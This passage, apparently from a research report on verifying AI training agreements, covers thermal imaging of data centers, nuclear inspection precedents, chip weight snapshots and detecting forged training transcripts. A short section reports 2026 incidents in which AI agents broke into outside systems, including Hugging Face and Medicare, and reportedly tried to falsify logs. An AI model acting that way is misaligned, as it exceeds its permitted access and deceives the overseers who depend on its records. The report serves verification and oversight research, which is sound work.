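In April the legal group commissioned a flight over the data center. The photographer used a handheld thermal camera in an airplane, according to Gillies in *Inside the reporting*. The images showed 33 of the 35 turbines giving off heat. A turbine stays hot for a while after it stops, so a single image can't prove that all 33 were generating power at that moment. Still, it is hard to see why 18 turbines in storage would have been hot.

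xAI also had a defense that didn't depend on the turbines being idle. Willison (2025) quotes a report that the company's consultant believed temporary equipment could run for up to 364 days a year without a permit. The images had shown that the turbines were hot, but they couldn't show whether running them was legal. In June, when the civil rights organization NAACP threatened to sue, it cited newer satellite images showing that xAI had removed some smaller turbines and installed three larger ones, according to NAACP's *Elon Musk’s xAI threatened with lawsuit over air pollution* (2025). xAI later removed its unpermitted turbines and obtained permits for the remaining 15, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *xAI built an illegal power plant to power its data center* (2026).

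The dispute then moved to Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI installed turbines for Colossus 2. Earthjustice's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026) compares images of the site with emails between xAI's consultant and state regulators. An aerial photograph from 31 October 2025 showed 18 turbines, which matched the emails, and a thermal image from the same day showed at least nine of them running. In early November the consultant wrote that all turbines of the two main types, which would be 17 of the 18, were operating. The thermal count was therefore a minimum, since some turbines may have been off that day or not clearly visible.

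Journalists at the news outlet Floodlight later flew a thermal drone over a neighbor's yard in Southaven, after a winter storm had delayed them by nearly a week. They consulted three experts before reporting that at least 15 turbines were running. If the turbines had stopped during the delay, the thermal images would have shown them cold.

All of these thermal images came from flights that someone commissioned after becoming suspicious. They could not show whether the Memphis turbines had been running in January, because nobody flew a thermal camera over them then. A foreign Verifier would also need permission to enter the airspace. The 1992 Treaty on Open Skies gave its members the right to fly over one another's territory with infrared sensors, but the observing state had to give at least 72 hours' notice. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021.

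### How many clear thermal images a run would leave

Clouds cover somewhat more than half of the world's land at any given time, on average. If half of all passes are clear, and each pass is independent of the last, the example run would leave the following:

| Thermal source | Clear images in 29 days | Chance of at least one | Clear images in 2.9 days | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
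| Landsat, every 8 days | 1.8 | 91% | 0.2 | 18% |
| ECOSTRESS, assumed to pass every 3 days | 4.8 | Over 99% | 0.5 | 48% |
| A commercial satellite with a standing daily order | 14.5 | Over 99% | 1.5 | 86% |

Landsat would usually miss the 2.9-day run on a million chips, although that run would give off about ten times as much heat at any given moment as the 29-day run. The chances in the last column are also somewhat too high because cloudy weather tends to last for days. In a region where only a fifth of passes are clear, Landsat's chance of recording the 29-day run falls from 91% to 55%.

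One or two clear images can't establish how long a site was active. If Landsat recorded a hot building on two dates 16 days apart, the Prover could say it had tested the equipment twice. A daily series of images would rule out that explanation, but the Verifier would have to order it before the run. The cheapest precaution is probably a standing order for thermal images of every declared site, kept in the Verifier's own archive. That would still depend on working satellites, and the camera on SatVu's first satellite, HotSat-1, failed in 2023 after about six months.

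The Prover can also calculate when public satellites will pass. It could reduce the load for an hour or two each time, which would slow a month-long run very little, and the roof might look cool in every image. But the utility's records would show dips that coincided with the passes, and satellites the Prover didn't know about might still detect the heat.

### Identical heat from permitted work

Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising for finding concealed data centers, because the heat is hard to mask. It is harder to judge from the heat what a data center was computing, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, whatever the chip is calculating.

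Like chip wear and meter data, images are therefore most useful for disproving a claim that a site was shut down. If the site was already running inference, a switch to training would barely change its temperature. With the synthetic load profiles described earlier, exhaust that is 15 °C warmer than the outside air during inference would be 16 °C warmer during training at the same fan speed. Slightly faster fans or an ordinary change in the weather would remove even that difference.

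The Memphis images showed hot turbines, which is evidence that the site was generating electricity, but not that a particular computing hall was using it. At Colossus 2, the turbines are about a mile from the data center, so an analyst has to establish that they supply it.

### Underground, underwater and disguised sites

A concealed data center still has to release its heat, but it can release it where satellites are unlikely to notice. Teague and colleagues worked out how much a cluster on the seabed would warm the surface. The temperature rise is roughly

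ΔT = P ÷ (c × v × w × d),

where P is the power, c is the heat needed to warm a cubic meter of seawater by one degree (about 4 million joules), v is the speed of the current, w is the width of the cluster and d is the depth of water that mixes with the heat. For 200 megawatts, a width of 100 meters and a mixing depth of 10 meters, a current of only 0.17 meters per second keeps the rise to 0.3 °C, which is within natural variation. Coastal currents are usually well above that speed. In a calm lake, 150 megawatts would warm the surface by about 0.7 °C, or 2.4 °C in summer, when less of the water mixes.

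Teague and colleagues conclude that satellites would probably miss a working underwater cluster except in shallow, calm water. Satellites have tracked warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometers, but that plant produced about 5,900 megawatts and released the heat at the surface. Teague and colleagues expect optical and radar images to be more useful while the Prover is building the cluster or sending ships to maintain it. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the power cables such a cluster needs.

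They also point out that monitoring would miss cables laid before an agreement took effect. Archived images partly solve this problem, because analysts can search images from years before the agreement for excavation, cable ships or new substations. But a cable for a secret data center may look like one for a wind farm, so analysts might not recognize it.

Teague and colleagues regard underground sites and disguised industrial buildings as easier ways to cheat than the seabed. Engineers can maintain the machines in a mine, and deliveries to an ordinary factory attract little attention. Even a hot roof would look normal if the data center replaced a steelworks or chemical plant. Scher and Thiergart would therefore rather track the chips than rely on finding secret data centers. Images are more dependable for checking an address that another source, such as a whistleblower or a shipping record,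 has supplied.

### Who controls the images

The Prover can't delete a foreign archive, but it may dispute what the archive contains. A Verifier that produces the only copy of a damaging image could have altered it. Landsat images are harder to dismiss because anyone can download them, and many institutions around the world already have copies. Fewer parties hold commercial images, and the US government can restrict what American satellite companies collect or sell. An international Verifier would do well to buy its own copies early and publish their hashes, so that any later change could be detected.

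| Trace | Who holds it | How fast the Prover can erase it | How long it lasts if left alone | Whether falsification shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical and radar images | Satellite companies, governments and their customers | It can't erase foreign copies | Decades | Altered images show against other copies; a disguised building may not |
| Public thermal images | US agencies and anyone who has downloaded them | It can't | Decades; Landsat's go back to the early 1980s | Altered images show against other copies; a load reduced during passes may show only in meter data |
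| Thermal images taken to order | The satellite company and the customer | It can't, unless it controls both | As long as either keeps them | Only if someone else has a copy or an earlier hash |
| Images from commissioned flights | The photographer and the client | It can't, but it can refuse the flight | As long as either keeps them | Possibly, if satellite images or company records disagree |

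## Investigations that reconstructed past activity

Nuclear inspectors doubted North Korea's account of its past nuclear activity because their chemical samples didn't match it. Then, in late 1992, American satellite photographs showed them that the country had disguised two sites near its plutonium plant. Nobody has yet investigated a hidden AI training run, so the closest precedents are nuclear cases like this one, a copyright lawsuit and a few incidents at AI companies.

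### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea gave the IAEA its first list of nuclear material on 4 May 1992. It claimed to have separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990 (*Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1993). *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) gives the declared amount as about 100 grams, too little for even a crude bomb. Inspectors sampled the plutonium, the waste and the residue inside the sealed cabinets (glove boxes) where workers had handled the purified metal.

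The residue worked as a clock. Plutonium-241, one of the isotopes (varieties) of plutonium, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the clock restarts from zero each time. After t years, the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is

2^(t/14.3) − 1,

ignoring americium's own, much slower decay. That is about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. The IAEA's results pointed to separate batches in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

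The plutonium also didn't match the waste. Fuel that stays in a reactor longer builds up a larger share of plutonium-240, and chemical separation hardly changes that share. Plutonium and waste from the same fuel should therefore have the same proportions of plutonium isotopes, but these didn't. In *Presentations by David Albright* (2000), Albright recalls that the inspectors compared this to finding one red glove and one yellow one, each missing its partner. He thinks that older inspection methods might have missed the discrepancies, and that the newer ones surprised North Korea.

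A mismatch doesn't prove bad faith. The IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, said that errors in such reports are common. North Korea attributed the mismatch to old waste from a 1975 experiment that had mixed with the new waste, but it produced few operating records to support this. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought North Korea's account could explain a few of the inconsistencies, but not the glove-box measurements.

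The samples were not enough to establish how much plutonium was missing from the declaration. It was a few tens of grams at most if the extra material came from a small research reactor, but could have been several kilograms if it came from the main reactor at Yongbyon.

Waste from the undeclared batches might have settled this, but North Korea had apparently hidden it. Satellite photographs from different years showed one waste site before and after workers covered it with earth. They also showed a two-story building whose lower floor was later hidden behind banked soil. Inspectors who visited the building in September 1992 saw only one story and had brought no equipment that could detect a basement. When the IAEA asked to return and take samples, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

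The fuel still in the main reactor offered another check. North Korea claimed that it was essentially the original fuel from 1986. The IAEA wanted to set aside a few hundred rods from known positions during unloading, because a rod's irradiation and position together would show how long it had been in the reactor. On 12 May 1994 North Korea told the agency that it had already begun unloading without these measures. It worked around the clock with a new, faster machine, and by 2 June the IAEA had lost the chance to do this check. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994) describes the loss as irreversible.

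North Korea still had all of the roughly 8,000 rods in a storage pond, and it had even offered to let inspectors sample them there. But nobody could tell any longer which part of the reactor each rod came from, so measuring them would have shown little. Inspectors of a data center could lose evidence in the same way if the Prover shuffled drives or accelerators that nobody had identified during an earlier visit.

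The amount of undeclared plutonium remained in dispute. Albright's 1994 article put the possible total at 6 to 13 kilograms, based partly on intelligence reports. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, notes that the agency still could not verify the declaration at the end of 1995. In 2008, 16 years after the declaration, North Korea gave an American delegation about 18,000 pages of operating records going back to 1986, according to the Arms Control Association. Those records might have helped the agency check the declaration.

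### South Africa's enriched uranium

South Africa cooperated far more, although it too hid its weapons program at first. It had built six nuclear weapons and part of a seventh, then dismantled them before its agreement with the IAEA took effect in September 1991, but it didn't admit this until March 1993. Inspectors at first found a store of highly enriched uranium and had to work out whether any was missing.

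Enrichment plants leave a physical record of their output. They divide natural uranium, which contains about 0.7% uranium-235, into a product with more of that isotope and waste with less. The totals have to balance:

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste + losses.

Making one kilogram of 90% enriched uranium takes about 218 kilograms of natural uranium and leaves 217 kilograms of waste, if the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, former inspectors recall trying to choose a random sample from thousands of waste drums on a hill where cobras lived.

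The inspectors also needed the history of the plant. Luckily, its operators had broken the rules by keeping 15 years of records, and the inspectors recalculated all 15 years with hand calculators. South Africa didn't let the records leave the country, but it released small samples. Agencies in several countries, including the FBI, dated the paper and ink and agreed on the results. One inspector had never doubted the records, because the operators' personal habits showed throughout them and he thought nobody could fake that.

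At first the figures did not balance. After four more visits and a closer study of shutdowns and chemical losses, the inspectors judged that the plant's output was consistent with South Africa's declaration, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). A discrepancy at a second plant, which made low-enriched uranium, was still unresolved. The inspectors also could not trace the natural and depleted uranium that had gone into the weapons program, since South Africa said it had kept no records of those transfers.

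The balance couldn't show what the uranium was for. But one of the inspectors says there was more than South Africa's research reactor could have needed, so the IAEA would have had to ask about weapons if the country had not admitted making them.

The inspectors then spent about four days checking the weapons records against components that South Africa had kept. Afterwards they helped burn the records in the desert so that nobody could use them to rebuild the bombs, which also means that nobody can repeat the check. A Verifier of AI training could face the same choice between keeping records and destroying them, because a training transcript detailed enough to check a dangerous model would also help someone reproduce it.

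Even with open access, reaching these conclusions took nearly two years. The IAEA had made 22 trips to South Africa by September 1993.

### Nuclear archaeology

A reactor keeps some of its history even when its paperwork is gone. In 1993 the physicist Steve Fetter gave the name nuclear archaeology to methods that estimate past production from a facility's own materials. In a graphite reactor, the method works as follows:

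1. The neutrons that turn uranium into plutonium also pass through the graphite, which contains traces of boron.
2. Boron-10 absorbs neutrons easily and boron-11 hardly at all, so the ratio of the two falls as the reactor runs.
3. Investigators drill small samples from many parts of the core and measure the ratio in each.
4. They use a computer model of the reactor to convert these measurements into a total amount of plutonium.

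The ratio in a sample is roughly

starting ratio × e^(−σΦ),

where σ measures how readily boron-10 absorbs neutrons and Φ is the total number of neutrons that have passed through each unit of area. Boron-10 runs out in reactors that have worked for a long time, so investigators use slower-changing elements such as titanium there. The result is a lifetime total. It doesn't show when the reactor made the plutonium or where the plutonium went, and investigators still have to compare it with the stocks that the state declared.

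The process that makes plutonium also changes the isotopes in a reactor's graphite, so an operator can't make plutonium without leaving this record. The change follows physical constants that operators and inspectors can measure but can't alter. To reverse it, an operator would have to replace the graphite or sort its impurities atom by atom.

Nothing in an ordinary data center is known to combine these properties. Chip wear is physical and partly permanent, but permitted work causes it too. Finished weights are a direct product of training, but they don't record when or where it happened, and the Prover can remove every copy. Fuses that permanently record days of operation would come closest if chipmakers built them in, but they would count inference and training alike. There is also no equivalent of the 217 kilograms of uranium waste, because a chip's heat disperses without leaving a residue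 that inspectors could measure and compare with the computation.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examined 24 IAEA tools and found that many depend on measuring nuclear material. Krawec considers a database of news, papers and other public information the easiest to adapt, though nuclear inspectors use it only as a supplement. She attributes much of the IAEA's success to comparing what a state reports, what inspectors measure and what outsiders supply. That comparison is possible without isotopes to measure, but each source is then easier to dispute.

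### OpenAI's deleted book datasets

OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, partly on two collections of books called Books1 and Books2. Authors who sued the company for copyright infringement in 2023 wanted to know which books the collections contained. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the company had stopped using both collections in late 2021 and deleted them in mid-2022. The two employees who had created them no longer worked there.

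OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 is strong evidence that the two collections existed, because it lists both and gives their sizes, which total 67 billion tokens. Staff messages about the deletion also survived. OpenAI first said it had deleted the data because it was no longer using it, then argued that its reasons were confidential legal advice. In November 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered the company to hand over internal messages and let the authors' lawyers question its in-house lawyers. OpenAI objected to the ruling.

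The messages had outlasted the data by more than three years. They could help explain why OpenAI deleted the books but were unlikely to provide a complete list of titles. The authors also had a court that could order disclosure and punish a refusal. A Verifier that asked a foreign government for its engineers' messages would have only the rights the treaty gave it.

### AI agents' activity in 2026

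Several incidents in 2026 tested whether developers had kept enough records to reconstruct what their own AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision) had done. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, examined more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. In findings published in August, METR established that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part, and tentatively suggested a motive. The agents had reportedly tried to falsify logs, so investigators who relied on logs alone might have reached a different account.

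In other incidents, the main difficulty was the delay before the activity was discovered or disclosed. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organizations during tests, as early as April. At least 91 days passed between the earliest event and the disclosure, though Anthropic may have discovered it sooner. OpenAI learned in August that its agents had accessed Medicare, the American public health insurance program, in June, a delay of one to three months. Measurements kept for the 15-day default of the Prometheus monitoring database would have expired before anyone at OpenAI knew to look for them.

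These developers had good reason to find out what had happened and could search their own machines. A Prover hiding a training run knows about it from the start and could use the same months to remove the evidence.

### What known cases leave out

Each of these cases became known because concealment failed, a court intervened or someone chose to disclose. Case reports can't provide a detection rate because they leave out violations that were successfully concealed. Ten known violations could be ten out of ten or ten out of a hundred. The IAEA missed Iraq's secret weapons program before the 1991 Gulf War, and Fischer notes that it received much criticism for this. Without the war, that program might not be among the known cases.

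Known cases also make discovery look faster than it is, because average delays leave out events that are still secret. The violators in these cases may have been less careful than a future Prover, which can read about their mistakes. North Korea did not expect the isotope tests, and the first sellers of used Seagate drives overlooked a second log.

Even so, a single case can show that a method works against a real opponent, which a laboratory experiment can't. The glove-box samples showed this for isotope analysis. A single failure is also informative. North Korea showed that a state under inspection could destroy the value of evidence in about three weeks when it unloaded its reactor, despite the IAEA's request to wait until safeguards were in place.

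### Staff as witnesses

Inspectors in South Africa reconstructed the history of the weapons program partly from interviews with its leading staff. Baker and colleagues regard interviews and whistleblower programs as two of the six main ways to verify an AI agreement, alongside national intelligence and three technical approaches. They point out that states could start interviews and whistleblower programs at short notice, while much of the technology is unfinished.

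Many people work on each large model. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in developers' papers and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. The companies defined contributors differently, and the lists probably omit construction workers, maintenance staff and suppliers.

Suppose that each of n people who know of a violation has a probability q of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

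1 − (1 − q)^n.

If each person has a 1% chance of disclosing the secret, which is only an assumption, the chance that at least one does is 94% for 287 people but 18% for 20. These figures also assume that people act independently, which is doubtful. Staff who all believe that a secret run protects their country, or who all fear the same police, will tend to stay silent together. Baker and colleagues call the reliability of these methods unclear and warn that a violator could confine the secret to a small, well-vetted group under surveillance.

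The example run would be hard to confine to such a group. Engineers have to prepare the data and training program, administrators have to free 100,000 accelerators for a month, and managers have to explain why other work has stopped. If the cluster fails every half hour, as Meta's experience suggests, the run is interrupted about 1,400 times, and technicians have to replace some parts.

But most of these people would not know that they had seen a violation. A technician knows that a hall was busy, but not what its chips were computing or what the Prover told the Verifier about them. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest letting employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence. A technician who saw the hall running in March could then contradict a declaration that it was shut down that month, but not a declaration that it was running a climate model.

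Baker and colleagues, like Wasil and colleagues, recommend regular in-person meetings, and they add anonymous reporting and financial rewards. Interviews can catch people who don't intend to reveal anything, because a group has to keep a false story consistent. To protect trade and military secrets, both sides would agree on a narrow set of questions beforehand. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

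As AI systems take over more engineering, a hidden training run will need fewer people and so may leave fewer witnesses, though someone will probably still have to build the data center and give the orders. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring AI systems that do this work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A Prover could remove that behavior, but the people who removed it would know about the plan.

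| Trace | Who holds it | How fast the Prover can erase it | How long it lasts if left alone | Whether falsification shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper operating records | The Prover | Hours, if it knows where all the copies are | Decades; South Africa's covered 15 years | Often, since laboratories can date paper and ink |
| Staff messages | The Prover, and sometimes the messaging company or former staff | Minutes, plus the time to find copies | Depends on settings; OpenAI's lasted over three years | Only if other copies or witnesses disagree |
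| Messages and files exchanged by AI agents | The developer | Minutes | Depends on settings | Possibly, if they contradict other logs |
| Memories of staff | The people themselves | It can't erase them, but it can isolate or threaten people | Years, though dates and details fade | Sometimes, if separate interviews conflict |

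## Weight snapshots saved by chips for later inspection

Accelerators keep no record of training comparable to the record in a reactor's graphite, but chipmakers could add one. In 2023 Shavit published the first detailed design for such a record. Each accelerator would occasionally save a hash of the weights in its memory, and inspectors could later ask the Prover to show which training run produced those weights.

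### How the snapshots work

During a run, each accelerator holds one shard of the model's weights and updates it at every step. The values in a shard depend on the starting weights, the training data and every update so far, so two different runs are extremely unlikely to produce the same one. Shavit's design uses this as follows:

1. At a random moment, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip. If snapshots came on a fixed schedule, the Prover could put other weights in memory just before each one.
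2. The firmware copies the shard to the Prover's storage and calculates its hash.
3. It writes the hash to a permanent memory on the chip that nothing else can change. Alternatively, the chip signs the hash, sends it to a server that the Verifier trusts, and waits for a receipt before resuming work.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for physical tampering and read the hashes.
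5. For each hash, the Prover supplies the matching shard and a training transcript that explains it.

The Prover can still delete the shard and the transcript within minutes, but the inspectors would then find a hash that the Prover couldn't explain. Shavit would treat this as a sign of guilt, much as a financial auditor would treat a refusal to cooperate.

Hashes take up almost no space. A chip that saves a snapshot every ten days produces about 37 hashes a year, or just over a kilobyte. The shards are much larger. If 175 accelerators share one copy of the example run's model, each holds about 11 gigabytes of weights. At one snapshot per chip every ten days, 100,000 chips would save 114 terabytes of shards a day, or 3.3 petabytes over the 29 days.

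The firmware also has to find the weights, which different programs keep in different parts of memory. Shavit suggests saving a copy of the program as well, so that the Verifier can work out later where the weights were. Recognising training is harder, because the same chips run other heavy computations and he knows of no straightforward way for firmware to tell the difference. Until someone finds one, some chips would need an exemption, and the Verifier would learn nothing about them. A Prover could try to hide a forbidden training run on those chips by labelling it as something else, such as a climate model.

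### How many chips inspectors need to examine

Shavit's formula gives the number of chips, s, that inspectors must examine in each interval to find at least one incriminating snapshot:

s = [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − x)] × I/L,

where

x = H/(a × L × C) × (1 − e^(−f × I)).

The symbols are:

- p, the chance of catching the run
- H, the largest run that the rules allow, in FLOP
- a, the FLOP that one chip can do in a day
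- C, the number of chips the Prover owns
- L, the length of the run in days
- I, the inspection interval in days
- f, the average number of snapshots each chip saves per day.

The first part of x is the share of the Prover's chips that a run of H FLOP needs if it lasts L days. The second part is the chance that a chip saves at least one snapshot in an interval. Their product is the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part in the run and holds evidence of it. The factor I/L lowers the number when a run lasts for several intervals, because inspectors get several chances to detect the run.

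Suppose that the rules allow 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the Prover owns 100,000 H100s, each chip saves 0.1 snapshots a day, and the Verifier wants a 90% chance of success. With L and I both at 30 days, the calculation is:

- An H100 can do 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so the run needs about 115,000 chip-days, or 3,800 chips for 30 days. That is 3.8% of the Prover's chips.
- The chance that a chip saves a snapshot in 30 days is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%, so x is 3.6%.
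- Inspectors must examine ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − 0.036) ≈ 62 chips every 30 days, or about 758 a year.

Shavit's table gives 771. For a limit of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, the table gives 60 chips a year, while the formula gives 45. The table's numbers match a common approximation that replaces ln(1 − x) with −x. This approximation is accurate when x is small, but leads to more inspections than necessary when x is larger.

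The formula applies to runs of at least 2H. A snapshot from the first H FLOP can't prove a violation, because the Prover could legally have stopped there, so inspectors need one from later in the run. To catch the example run reliably, the Verifier would therefore need to set H at 5 × 10^25 FLOP or less.

At that limit, inspecting two chips would give a 94% chance of catching the example run on a site's 100,000 older chips, because every chip takes part and most save a snapshot in the second half. If the Prover instead used a million chips and finished in 2.9 days, inspectors would need to examine 16 chips for a 90% chance. A very short run may end before inspectors can arrive, but snapshots can still reveal it, because their total number depends on the chip-days used. Shavit proves that spreading a run over more chips can't lower the chance of detection. Using fewer chips for longer does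 lower it, but by less than 5% in his calculations, even for a run that lasts 100 times as long.

Several companies or sites could each contribute a few chips to a shared run. To address this, Shavit proposes that an international Verifier sample all the world's chips as if one Prover owned them. For a run of about 10^25 FLOP and ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he estimates 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The number of inspections needed rises in proportion to the world's total computing power, so the estimate would soon be out of date.

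These figures all assume that every hash survives until an inspector reads it. If the chip's permanent memory had room for only ten hashes, new ones would replace the oldest after about 100 days, barely longer than a 90-day interval. The Prover could also destroy chips, but to remove the evidence in the worked example, it would have to destroy nearly all of the 3,800 that took part. Shavit proposes that the Verifier investigate any loss on that scale.

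The figures also depend on a complete list of the Prover's chips, firmware that the Prover can't replace, and a reliable way to recognise a false transcript. Shavit assumes that the chips train at their full peak speed. Real runs are slower and need more chip-days, so they leave more snapshots, which helps the Verifier.

### How a Verifier would check a transcript

The Verifier could repeat the whole run from its transcript, but this would take as much computation as the original. It also wouldn't reproduce the weights exactly, because chips often add numbers in a slightly different order each time, and the rounding differences accumulate. *Proof-of-learning*, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, avoids both problems by repeating only short segments:

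1. The developer saves checkpoints throughout the run and records the data it used between them.
2. The Verifier checks that the starting weights look random and selects some pairs of neighboring checkpoints.
3. For each pair, it loads the first checkpoint and repeats the training up to the second.
4. It accepts the segment if its own result is close enough to the second checkpoint.

Choi and colleagues measure closeness as

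error = (distance between the two results) ÷ (average distance that the two results moved from the first checkpoint).

In Shavit's design, the repeated segment also has to lead to the shard that the chip hashed.

Even one segment can take a long time to repeat. If the example run saves a checkpoint every hour, a Verifier with 1,000 chips of the same kind needs 100 hours per segment. It would therefore check only a small sample. If a fraction q of the segments is false and the Verifier repeats m of them at random, it finds at least one false segment with probability

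1 − (1 − q)^m.

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that this formula roughly matched its experiments on small models. With 29 checks, the Verifier has a 95% chance of detecting a false segment if a tenth of the segments are false, but only about a 4% chance if just one of 700 is. A Prover may need only one false segment, which could join the beginning of one run to the end of another.

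### Forged transcripts and how to detect them

Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning to settle who owns a model. In an ownership dispute, the likely cheat is a thief who has the finished weights but not the original records, and who wants to forge them for less than the training cost. A Prover in an arms control agreement has the real transcript and may be willing to spend more than the original run cost to produce a false one. Shavit calls this harder problem *proof-of-training-transcript* and leaves it open. Choi and colleagues address *proof-of-training-data*, which concerns only what data the developer used.

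Researchers soon found ways to forge proofs that pass the original method's checks. *OVIG* (2026), a more recent proposal for verifying training, cites a 2023 paper whose title calls proof-of-learning "more broken than you think" and whose co-authors include Nicolas Papernot, one of the method's inventors. Some forgeries use starting weights or data that lead to a chosen result. Choi and colleagues prevent this by having the developer hash every item of training data, combine these hashes with a small number it chooses, and hash the result. This final hash determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character of the data completely changes both, so the developer can't adjust the data to suit a particular outcome.

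The other defence uses the model's temporary tendency to fit recent data too closely, called memorization. Choi and colleagues measure it as

memorization = (average loss on unseen text) − (loss on the passage).

If the transcript is true, memorization of each batch of data should peak at the first checkpoint after the model trains on it. The test only requires running the model, which takes less compute than training it, so the Verifier can apply it to every segment.

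Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 checkpoints. They then simulated several kinds of false transcript:

| False claim | What remains detectable | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate runs are one | The weights jump at the join, and the model hasn't memorized the earlier data | Clearly visible |
| Invented checkpoints came from training | The model hasn't memorized the data it supposedly just used | Clearly visible, using 1% of the data |
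| The model trained on data that the developer left out | Too many passages show little memorization | Visible even when only 5% of the data was missing |
| The model trained on nothing else | The weights move further than they should | Visible in a segment with 50% more data of the same kind, or 5% more of a different kind |

Testing 1% of the data takes about 1.3% as much compute as the training. For the example run, that would occupy 1,000 of the older chips for about 38 days. The memorization effect was clearer in a model with a billion weights than in a smaller one, but it was weaker near the end of training.

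Undeclared extra data is the hardest to detect, because the Verifier can't test for passages it doesn't know about. Liu and Sharma (2026) criticize memorization tests for this reason in *Training Witnesses*. A large violation of a limit on run size would be easier to detect, because it needs a lot of extra data. To turn a declared run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP into one of 10^26, the Prover would have to double the training. If it spread the extra data over the whole run, almost any segment the Verifier repeated would produce the wrong weights. If it put the data in a few segments, the weights would probably change by a suspiciously large amount in those segments. Choi and colleagues expect to miss modest additions to a few segments, but these matter more for hidden backdoors than for total computation.

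Reinforcement learning is a bigger gap because the model produces its own training data as it goes, so the developer can't fix the order of the data beforehand. Choi and colleagues' method can handle data that arrives in large batches by choosing a new order for each batch, but it doesn't cover continuous reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues also warn that a Prover might write a training program that only appears to train, so the Verifier would have to examine the code as well.

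None of these tests has been proven to catch every forgery. But the Verifier has an advantage, because the Prover must hand over hashes of its transcript before knowing which tests the Verifier will use. Baker and colleagues add that the Verifier could re-examine stored programs once better tests exist. A Prover that forges a transcript today would then also risk being caught by tests developed over the next few years, provided that the transcript still exists.

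### Keeping transcripts until inspectors arrive

In Shavit's design, the Prover would have to keep transcripts for every run on the sampled chips, not only the largest. Otherwise inspectors couldn't tell whether an unexplained shard came from a small run or a forbidden one. A cluster that saves a 14-terabyte checkpoint every hour produces about 30 petabytes in 90 days, enough to fill 1,000 large drives.

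The cost would still be modest. Baker and colleagues price a two-terabyte drive at $90 and an H100 at $2 an hour. At those prices, 30 petabytes of drives cost about $1.4 million, while renting 100,000 H100s for 90 days costs about $430 million. Storing one copy therefore adds about 0.3% to the rental cost, and storing three adds about 1%. Faster storage would be more expensive, and the chips lose some time whenever they pause to save. Baker and colleagues estimate a lower cost, around 0.01% or less, but only for storing the text that users send to a finished model, which takes up far less space than checkpoints.

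Confidentiality is a harder problem. A transcript contains everything needed to steal the model, and the data may include medical records or state secrets. Shavit proposes that the Verifier receive only hashes at first. The Prover would later load the real files into a *trusted cluster*, a small group of computers guarded by both sides, with no outside connection or permanent storage. The cluster would confirm that the files match the hashes, run the tests, and report only whether the transcript passed.

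A trusted cluster protects the data during the check but not in the months before it. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest storing sensitive data for short periods, "perhaps days", especially when the Verifier has found no discrepancies. They also suggest letting the data's owners store it themselves or keeping only a random sample.

The Prover's duty to keep training transcripts has to last at least as long as the interval between inspections, plus the time the Verifier needs to run its tests. Suppose the rules let the Prover delete transcripts after seven days and inspectors come every 90. The inspectors could check only the last week's work, or 8% of the interval. The chips would still hold hashes from the other 83 days, but the Prover could truthfully say that it had deleted the transcripts explaining them, as the rules allowed, so the unexplained hashes would not be incriminating.

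Nguyen and colleagues show how a developer can store fewer checkpoints. The developer first records a hash of each stage's checkpoints on a shared ledger. An unpredictable random draw then selects the segments to be checked, and the developer keeps those and deletes the rest. In their experiments, this reduced checkpoint storage by a factor of 5 to 17.

For the example run, the Verifier could draw one of each day's 24 hourly segments. The Prover would keep two checkpoints a day, or about 0.8 petabytes over the whole run instead of 9.7, and could delete everything else within about a day. The Prover and Verifier would have to communicate between visits so that the Prover can submit its hashes and learn which segment was drawn.

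Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that revealing the draws during the run also creates a weakness. If the total number of checks is fixed, a developer can see when few or none remain. The Verifier could avoid this by selecting every segment independently with the same probability, so that the developer could not use earlier draws to predict later ones.

### Systems built since 2023

Researchers have tested parts of this approach, but mostly to make scientific results trustworthy. Nguyen and colleagues ran 2,700 training runs on models with 100,000 to 500,000 weights, at least two million times smaller than the model in the example run. They found that a false run could copy an honest run's statistics well enough to pass every statistical test they tried. Repeating segments of training caught such runs. Their full system also requires the Verifier to train its own model for comparison, which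 brings the total computation to 1.5 to 2.3 times the amount needed to repeat the run. At the scale of the example run, only the segment checks would be practical.

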